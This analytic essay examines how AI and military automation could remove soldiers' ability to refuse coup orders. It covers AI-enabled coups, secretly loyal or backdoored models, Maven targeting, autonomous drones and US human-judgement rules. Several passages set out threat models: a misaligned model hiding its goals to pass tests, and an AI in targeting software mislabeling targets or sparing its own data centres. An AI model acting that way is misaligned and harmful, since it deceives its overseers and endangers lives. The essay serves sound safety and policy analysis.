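The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* dates the collapse from Alpha's refusal, which probably gives the unit too much credit. Commanders had obeyed nearly every earlier order, including the one to bring tanks into the capital. Pavel Grachev, who led the airborne troops, helped plan the assault and later testified that he had thought it a dubious idea but had not said so. The commander in Leningrad announced the state of emergency on television, then became neutral when the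 coup began to fail, much as Singh's account would predict. Yazov halted the troops after hearing how large the crowd was. The forces were willing to deploy and balked only when they might have to kill a great many people. The crowd and the memory of Vilnius made the order to attack harder to obey.

Delay can work as well as refusal. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where police, soldiers and party militia stood ready to stop them. Local officials waited for instructions from Berlin, and when none came in time they let the march go ahead. In Seoul, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and troops entered the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote against it within hours. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving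 such an order.

In all of these cases except Vilnius, somebody had time to hesitate. Vilnius shows that the possibility of refusal offers little protection when the victims are few and far from the capital, and when the men given the orders have not yet learned what they will suffer for obeying.

### Coups without soldiers to persuade

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed how automation would affect this check in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. AI was far short of this when they wrote.

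One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when they conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, although nobody may have been planning a coup when the military bought the robots.

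An AI could also have a secret loyalty. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AIs and tells them to build the next generation to secretly serve him. That generation builds its successor the same way, and eventually such systems design or run a country's weapons. The military would test what it bought, but the tampering might have happened several generations earlier, and the only AI able to find it might come from the same company.

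The report's remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI, which could help someone who starts without a loyal army. Rising costs, faster AI progress and government centralisation may leave only a few leading projects, and within each project a handful of executives or officials may keep the strongest models to themselves. They could use those models to hack the army's robots, build weapons in secret, or pursue older methods such as propaganda, selective prosecutions and the search for legal loopholes. More than 200 coups succeeded without AI between 1950 and 2010.

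Singh's account closely fits a scenario in which the army still consists of people, but most of them take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few officers hack the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This serves the same purpose as capturing the radio station, except that each officer hears the news from a source he trusts.

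A coup might not require much automation either. Davidson argues on AXRP that someone who secretly controlled 10% of an automated force could win if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing is therefore not necessarily a safe default to design into these systems. In Moscow it was enough for soldiers to stand aside because the plotters had nobody else to send, but a plotter whose own machines will act could still succeed if the rest of the force stayed neutral.

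Davidson thinks a president would have fewer technical problems than a company, because a president could openly ask for loyal machines. The president is commander-in-chief, and drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it. Davidson is not confident that the text of the US Constitution would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president, though he thinks such an army would violate its spirit. A company would have to hide its tampering from its own staff and from anyone who tested an old copy of the model years later. It would then have to gain control of hundreds of specialised military systems, since a general-purpose model is unlikely to operate every drone. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up".

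### When nobody gives the orders

Davidson gives AI takeover roughly the same probability, and the two dangers have much in common. A secretly loyal model and a misaligned model that is hiding its goals both behave well in tests and later act against their users. Either could use an automated army without persuading any soldiers.

A coup could turn into an AI takeover. If a president wrongly believed his robot army was loyal to him, he might use it to seize power and remove everyone able to resist, after which the machines could remove him.

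The main difference is that a person gives the orders in a coup. That person has to want power badly enough to commit a serious crime, and has to ask for things that an engineer or auditor might notice. An AI takeover doesn't require any person to want it, and the developers may be honest and have done their best. But a human plotter can give a model help that a misaligned model would lack, so Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier. A large team of AIs could spend a long time teaching a model to pass the tests, while a misaligned model would have to work out for itself what the tests were and when to act.

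If alignment research taught developers to make AI do exactly what its owner wanted, a takeover by misaligned AI would become less likely, but a president who wanted an obedient army could have one. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, put this point to Davidson, who replied that a coup could go ahead even if alignment remained unsolved, as long as the plotter believed his machines were aligned.

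Fear of misalignment might still deter some people from attempting a coup. Filan imagined the head of an AI company who was 95% sure that his model had no hidden aims. He probably has a comfortable life already, and a coup would carry a 5% risk of handing power to the model. Davidson agreed that this would make a worried company hesitate, but he expects that many companies won't be very worried and will already be deploying their AI widely for ordinary commercial reasons.

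Many precautions help against both misaligned AI and coups, including audits for hidden aims and security that even senior executives cannot get around. To catch a misaligned AI, a company looks for models doing work that nobody authorised, but to prevent a coup it also has to examine authorised work, because the plotter may be the person who authorises it. The two aims may conflict over whether a government should merge AI development into a single project. A merger could reduce racing and make models harder to steal, but it could also give one small group sole access to the best AI.

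### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Automated forces could still refuse orders if developers built them to do so. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an AI agent designed to serve its user only within the law and to refuse unlawful instructions. The law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it the rights of a person, and the people directing it could also be liable. Some customers might instead prefer to buy an "AI henchman", which serves its user whether or not the instructions are legal.

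Law-following machines could be a better check than human soldiers. The colonel in the earlier example joined a coup he disliked because he expected it to win. A law-following machine would refuse to join a coup no matter who was winning, so plotters would gain nothing by seizing the radio station. If plotters knew in advance that the army would refuse, most might never try.

Forethought's report recommends training military AI to comply with the law and dividing up the power to command it. Large groups of autonomous weapons might need approval from several people before they acted. Larger changes of objective would require more people to approve them, and a court could possibly veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, the report suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, and their refusal could stop a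 coup, as it did in Moscow.

Machines can be less likely than human commanders to stop a plot, even if each machine is more likely to refuse an illegal order. If a plot needs twenty units and each human commander has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. If copies of one law-following model run all twenty units, a trick that fools one copy fools them all. Even if the model refuses 99% of the time, the plot has a 1% chance of success, more than ten times as high as with human commanders. This comparison overstates the human advantage because, as Singh's work shows, commanders do not decide independently. Using several unrelated models would also reduce the machines' disadvantage.

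An order's legality may be unclear in the situations that matter. Davidson describes "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually packs the courts and the legislature and changes the law in his own favour. By the time he gives the decisive order, it may be legal. Deferring to the supreme court would not make an AI safer if the judges were the ones seizing power. Forethought's report suggests a more promising but less well-defined approach, in which the AI predicts what a court would decide if its members were acting in good faith.

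Machines that enforced the law too faithfully could cause a different problem. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally. Nobody now has to decide in advance what an army would do if, for example, California tried to leave, but Davidson accepted that an automated army would have a built-in answer.

Existing law may also be poorly suited to AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts, such as intent, that are hard to apply to an AI. Some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI agents take them at enormous speed and scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules that stop human traders from manipulating financial markets.

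*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that developers cannot simply write legality into a model. Modern AI learns its behaviour in training, and that behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules. This objection matters most for misaligned AI, which could obey the law for as long as it needed to hide its misalignment. Even imperfect training to refuse unlawful orders might therefore stop many human plotters but give little protection against a misaligned model.

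### Refusing to work

People can also resist a government by refusing to work for it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. The soldiers had weapons, but they needed everyone else to keep the country running. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused.

Elites have shared power partly for non-military reasons, which is one reason to doubt that military automation is the main danger. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a literature review presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argues that elites agreed to share power partly because they needed people. Governments found it easier to raise mass armies when they extended political rights to the men who served, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major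 wars. Industry needed educated workers. Falling inequality also helped, because the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution.

AI could weaken all of these conditions. The review's abstract concludes that the automation of labour and a possible rise in inequality threaten democracy most, and that military automation contributes. On this view, much as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a country could lose its democracy while its army was still entirely human.

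The ranking is based on a reading of the literature, not a measurement of the two effects. The review's conclusion describes both the economic and military paths but does not identify either as worse. The ranking also concerns a decline over decades, whereas a government may have only days to stop a coup and would rely on its armed forces to do it.

Armed civilians would probably be a poor substitute for soldiers and police who can refuse orders. Von Knebel finds little correlation worldwide between democracy and high civilian gun ownership. Libya had about 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but bringing down Muammar al-Qaddafi still required help from NATO air power.

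## What armed forces have handed to machines

Soldiers can refuse an order only where an attack still needs them. Software now does much of the finding and recognising of targets for the US military, and it steers some drones over Ukraine for the last part of their flight. People still approve nearly all attacks, and they load, launch, fly and repair nearly all the weapons.

### A strike, step by step

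A strike has six main steps: finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, choosing whether and how to attack it, attacking it and assessing the damage. The best-documented software for this work is Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces.

Armed forces searching for targets collect far more images than people can look at. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven now runs computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, on live feeds from drones and satellites. It marks each possible target on the user's screen with a yellow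 box.

The software proposes a label for the object, and an analyst accepts or corrects it. The same map shows radar, intercepted signals and documents, so the analyst can compare evidence without changing systems. Early versions worked badly. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book on the programme, described a trial in Somalia in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so the labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. After more work, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

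Software can also track a moving object, though minor interference can make it fail. When the Pentagon tried Maven's algorithms on drone boats, the algorithms sometimes lost the ship they were tracking because of ocean spray on the lens.

A person then picks the target. Maven suggests aircraft and weapons that could attack it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike before ordering the attack from the same screen. In most cases a human crew flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. Users then watch the sensor feeds to judge whether the attack worked.

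Manson found that the Maven team's own decision cycle had people at six points, which don't match these six steps exactly. The software replaces people at three of those points and leaves them only supervising at a fourth. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. Her count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, so it may understate what the software does now.

Machines took over every step of finding and destroying a target decades ago, in cases where the target was simple enough. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that entered service around 1980, uses radar to detect an incoming missile, assesses the threat from its speed and course, fires, and checks whether the missile was destroyed. The crew can switch this automatic mode on and off. The navy accepted it because a fast missile leaves only seconds to respond and very little else at sea moves like one. But the gun reaches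 only a few kilometres, and an AI that controlled every Phalanx could not use them to hold a government building. Automatic firing matters for the threshold only in weapons that could be useful against people trying to stop an AI.

### Maven's numbers

The United States used Maven on a new scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The paper also reports that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that a language model then raised it to 5,000.

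The figure for targets struck comes from a press briefing on 8 April by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It appears in *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. CENTCOM, which ran the campaign, had given the same total two days earlier in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Neither source gives the number of targets that Maven helped to find.

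The figures for daily capacity have a much weaker source. CSIS traces the tenfold gain from computer vision and the further fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book. The official worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which helped to run Maven and so had an interest in its reputation. Some retellings also change what the numbers measure. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* describes American forces as "hitting" that many targets, whereas Steckler writes only of processing them.

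The campaign was much slower than that. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or 7% of the claimed capacity. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, probably with the help of lists prepared in advance. The pace then fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, or roughly 460 a day, which leaves about 280 a day for the remaining 25 days. If the official's estimate is even roughly right, the limit was probably the supply of aircraft, bombs or worthwhile targets, and faster analysis would have added little force.

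Speed helps most with dynamic targets, the military's term for targets that appear when aircraft are already in the air. Caine counted 4,000 of them, or about 105 a day. CENTCOM told Manson that AI had cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. She cautions that the high number of strikes was not necessarily due to AI.

The change in staffing may matter more for AI control than the change in speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. The reduction may be smaller in a real war, which is harder than an exercise. But a smaller cell has fewer people who might notice a strange order, question it or refuse to pass it on.

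MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the Army wants to speed up targeting further, to a thousand decisions an hour for a unit. If a cell of 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### One language model in the targeting system

Language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections from computer vision, answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language and suggest courses of action. Until 2026 Maven's language functions ran on Claude, because its maker, Anthropic, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks.

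That arrangement broke down over a contract. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, then said the change would be hard because "we were single-threaded on one vendor" and adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work.

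A fault in that one model could have affected users throughout the military, since Manson says all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, use Maven. Michael promised never to depend on a single model again. His reasons were commercial and operational, but using several vendors would also make it harder for one misaligned model to influence every target list. The benefit would be smaller if each command still used only one vendor.

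The dispute also showed that a vendor may know little about what its model does in a war. Manson says nobody outside the military can fully see how it uses vendors' tools on classified networks. If a model began to recommend odd targets, the developer's engineers might be the last to hear of it, even though they might be best able to recognise the problem.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler. Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. Their weak point is the radio link, which a jammer can cut just as a drone approaches its target.

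With terminal guidance, a drone can continue towards its target if it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot selects the target on a screen, and software locks on to its image. The software covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone.

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, she wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones per success without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 with it. Steckler describes the measure as the share of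 drones that reach their target, so a drone can count as a success and still do little damage. He adds that the precision of the strikes remains low.

At first, these drones made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. In August 2026, Steckler said fully pilot-operated FPVs still vastly outnumbered semi-autonomous ones, which suggests Ukraine fell well short of that aim.

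Steckler concludes that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, and often a whole crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another, also fly under at least one pilot's control. The head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones can carry out most of the pursuit of an attacking drone, but an operator still has to choose the target and give the command.

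Small drones have little room for powerful computers, and the best object-recognition models that can run on them perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Soldiers also try to fool object-recognition systems. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine use inflatable decoys and heat-masking cloaks.

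### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Two weeks after Steckler's paper appeared, the *New York Times* published an investigation that seemed to contradict its statement about pilots. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone had dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its onboard software had then chosen what to hit, probably the propane tanks.

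According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the investigation, the reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to analyse video, but this shows only what the drones might have been able to do. Neither had an antenna for remote control, though a drone on a fixed route wouldn't need one either. The strongest evidence was an unencrypted module with terrain images and code, from which the specialists concluded that the makers had trained the system to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

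Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this, according to Outlook India (2026), and the experts' conclusions come largely from the country under attack. Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings held up. In March 2025, she had told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that such weapons were not yet in use in Ukraine.

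The drone described in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) was not quite fully autonomous, because people chose the city and the petrol station, and the software only had to pick an object in a small area. It would still count as an autonomous weapon system under the usual definition, because it selected and engaged its target after launch without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* sets a higher standard, in which a drone receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method itself. It finds that nobody has fielded such a system, although Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U.

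Ukraine appears to have tried something similar. Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. If either account is true, the claim that every system needs a pilot is too strong, though it probably still holds for nearly all the drones in daily use.

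| Step | US air strike with Maven | Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | Zaporizhzhia drone, as investigators describe it | Phalanx gun in automatic mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Software, with people checking | Pilot, sometimes with software | People chose the site; software found the object | Software |
| Identify | Software proposes, analyst confirms | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software | Software |
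| Track | Mostly software | Software after lock-on | Software | Software |
| Choose | Person | Pilot | Software, within the chosen site | Software, within the crew's settings |
| Engage | Usually a human crew | Software for the last stretch | Software | Software |
| Assess | People, using sensor feeds | People | Unknown | Software |

The Zaporizhzhia drone is the most autonomous attacking weapon in this comparison, but it would be hard for a misaligned AI to use. If it had no receiver, neither a Russian officer nor an AI could redirect it after launch. The AI would have to alter the software beforehand or control the people who chose the destination. A remotely piloted drone is less autonomous but might be easier to hijack, since it is built to accept commands from elsewhere.

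### What pushes automation on

Jamming is the most immediate pressure to automate drones, because a drone that can navigate and recognise targets by itself doesn't need a radio link or GPS. The US military expects China to jam its drones if there is a war over Taiwan, according to Manson. But many drones in Ukraine now avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control, by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands.

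Armed forces also have an incentive to automate for speed. If two forces have equally good weapons, the one that needs an hour to approve each shot may lose to the one that needs a minute. Pilots have reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The wait in Afghanistan was longer because of stricter rules, not slower technology. A government could shorten it by changing the rules and still leave the decision to people, but people could not approve shots as fast as a machine.

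In Greenblatt's imagined coup, rivalry drives the United States and China to build robot armies. Neither country has such an army today, so their rivalry mostly affects budgets and plans.

War puts all of these pressures on an army at once. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it now sometimes takes two weeks. Its leaders resisted FPV drones as low-quality technology until Russia gained an advantage with them. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when new equipment fails, "we simply stop using it." This works for a cheap drone with a pilot, but it would be a dangerous way to test a system that might hide its faults.

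American procurement can move quickly too. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a one-way attack drone it had copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds. He uses autonomous drones as his main example and asks which obstacles would remain in a total war against an equally strong opponent.

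| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical problems | Drones carry too little computing power for the best models | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, though some units left the drones behind | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems and had delivered hundreds by its deadline | Much faster decisions |
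| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries, minerals and simple chips | More factories, but missing components take years to replace |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Faster tests, with some minimum standard |
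| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update during fighting with the Houthis because he was unsure about using it | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Faster approval, with human authority likely to remain in the near term |

These forecasts rest on interviews and historical cases, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. World War II supports both sides of the argument. American industry expanded enormously, but the United States had two years to prepare before entering the war. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production, then lost more of these aircraft to engine trouble than to the enemy.

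Steckler expects a major war to favour large numbers of cheap drones with human pilots over a few advanced autonomous ones. War might therefore bring both more automation and more human operators. That would make a sudden shift to an army without people less likely, at least while small drones have limited computing power.

Most of the barriers delay AI control unintentionally. A battery shortage slows an autonomous fleet whether or not its software is trustworthy, and the shortage ends when someone builds a battery factory. Testing and human oversight, by contrast, can reveal a fault or stop an attack. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise and keep these two but remove many of the other barriers. The Pentagon has already weakened testing in peacetime, cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and budget by 80% in May 2025.

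Software faces fewer of the eight barriers than drones do. Copying a targeting program requires no factory, and a developer can update it overnight. It still needs data centres and its users' trust, but armies can probably automate staff work much sooner than weapons.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is now trying to remove several of these barriers at once. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems. According to MeriTalk, a letter of 19 October from Owen West and Max Strasiser says the project should lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Its commander would hold four-star rank, normally the highest in the US military.

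The project is meant to put robotics companies in direct contact with military units. Funding for each product would then depend on how it performs in exercises, competitions and combat. This addresses a weakness that ruined the Army's pairing of Shadows and Apaches, where leaders kept a poor system for years because nobody rewarded honest reports of failure. Hegseth has also said the command would have "service-like authorities", which suggests it would have some of the powers the Army or Navy has over its own equipment.

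Commanders in different regions could choose different mixes of machines, since a war in the Pacific would need different equipment from one in Europe. If they also bought software from unrelated developers, no single model would run the whole force. But a central command might later standardise the software to save money and make the machines work together.

The plan is likely to be hard to carry out. Replicator missed its target despite strong support from senior leaders, partly because it had to use the existing services' money and contracting methods. The October letter gives no date for the start of operational tests. Success in combat would also be poor evidence that an AI system has no hidden aims.

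### China, Russia and Israel

Much less is publicly known about other armed forces, and most of it comes from their own governments or their rivals. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that people should keep primacy in military AI and that weapons must stay under human control, according to Outlook India. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that an American defence intelligence official said China saw a race "to be the first to weaponize AI". Both sources have reason to influence how threatening China appears, so neither statement shows which decisions Chinese forces have automated.

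Chinese drones make up more than 80% of the world market, and both Russia and Ukraine depend on Chinese parts. If small drones become able to operate without pilots, China could probably build an autonomous fleet faster than any other country. China is also reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, which implies that it expects to face automated forces.

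Russia offers the strongest physical evidence of weapons that choose their own targets. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Russia was testing a new system between May and July 2026, Цензор.НЕТ reports, and local authorities told investigators that petrol stations and fuel pumps were among the targets. Ukrainian intelligence also reports finding an Nvidia Jetson in a new Russian missile, the S-71M, and thinks it may have guided the missile. These tests and recovered parts don't show how many such weapons Russia has.

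Israel says that its software helps intelligence analysts compare sources and find material relevant to possible targets. It says that human analysts identify each target, an authorised officer approves it and a commander decides whether to strike. As described, this procedure leaves more of the work to people than Maven does in the United States. But Israel's account omits how many targets an officer approves in a day.

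### How much an AI could do without human hands

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of military work that an AI could do alone. That share depends heavily on whether one counts decisions or physical force.

A misaligned AI that controlled all of Maven's software could find, label and track targets, rank the available weapons and present a plan, which covers more than half of the six steps. It might also be able to order a strike. Maven's users give orders through the same screen, so an AI that controlled an officer's account could perhaps send a false order that looked genuine. It is unknown whether the order would get past checks elsewhere in the military.

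The order would then reach people. CENTCOM's fact sheet for the Iran war lists more than 20 kinds of aircraft, from bombers and fighters to tankers. Only two of them, the MQ-9 and LUCAS drones, fly without anyone on board, and even those need people to arm, fuel and launch them. The list shows how much of the most automated air campaign so far still depended on crews, although it counts types rather than missions and includes unnamed "special capabilities".

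Few weapons complete an attack without a further human decision. Those that do include defensive guns such as Phalanx, on ships with human crews, and experimental drones that people have to send towards a target. The share of physical force that an AI could use today without human help is therefore close to zero.

An AI inside the targeting software could still do great harm by deceiving the crews. It might label a hospital as a command post, or leave its own data centre off every target list. A pilot who attacks a building from several kilometres away can rarely check who is inside. But the deception would work only while people trusted the software. Once the AI acted openly, commanders could disconnect Maven and go back to maps, radios and separate intelligence systems.

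Armed forces that went back to the old methods would lose much of their speed, though perhaps not enough to save the AI. One official credited Maven with 5,000 targets a day, up from just under 100. An air force striking even 50 targets a day could destroy many data centres and power stations in a week. This option depends on people who still know the old methods, and it will weaken as targeting cells shrink from thousands of staff to a few dozen.

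Physical automation may advance first in large aircraft, which can carry sensors and computers that small drones cannot. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for machines such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside fighter pilots. Ground crews would still have to arm and fuel it, but no pilot would be aboard to refuse an order after take-off.

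## Rules requiring human judgement over force, and how approval works in practice

If no pilot is aboard, only the person who approves the attack can refuse it. The United States, China and Israel all say they keep people in charge of such decisions, and the Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. That policy lets machines do more than the phrase "human control" suggests. It also does little to ensure that the person approving an attack knows more than the software displays.

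### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. The crew of an MQ-9 drone, for example, watches a target on video and then fires the missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, fires at incoming missiles unless an operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was probably in this category, if it chose its own target and had no receiver.

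Outlook India points out that these are not agreed legal categories. A weapon can move from one to another without any change in its design. A supervisor who has two seconds to react is on the loop in name only, and if a drone attacks after losing its radio link, its operator is out of the loop. Diplomats therefore mostly ask whether a weapon picks and attacks its own targets after someone activates it. The person who activates such a weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

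### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. Campaigners want a stricter standard, which they call meaningful human control.

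The Congressional Research Service describes the directive's requirement as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve every shot. A commander could satisfy the requirement by choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit, then launching a weapon that picks its own targets within those limits. The commander makes this judgement before the attack, so its quality depends on how accurately they predict what the weapon will find.

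Under a US Defense Department directive, senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised guns such as Phalanx that defend a ship against attacks too fast for people to counter. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, though a legal review must still take place. Commanders are most likely to report an urgent need during a war, when they also have the most reason to automate.

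Outsiders cannot tell how often weapons pass the review, fail it or receive a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

The directive also leaves out much of the software that matters most to AI control. A drone that chooses between two trucks may need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while a language model that ranks thousands of targets for crewed aircraft may not, even though a misaligned AI could do far more in the second role. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

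President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Shortly before the November talks in Geneva, Outlook India still described the directive in its old terms.

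Trump's memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A robot army loyal only to a president would therefore not meet this requirement if it carried out plainly illegal orders. The memorandum doesn't explain how a machine should recognise an illegal order.

US military planners already expect people to play a smaller part in targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that people initiate actions in current systems, but it envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, though it also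 tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts are compatible, since the doctrine envisages AI initiating actions in future systems and the official didn't say which decisions are critical.

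### The Senate panel's version

The Pentagon can easily rewrite a directive on its own. In its June 2026 draft of the annual defence policy act, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the human judgement requirement and the review process into law. The draft also spells out the requirement, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets.

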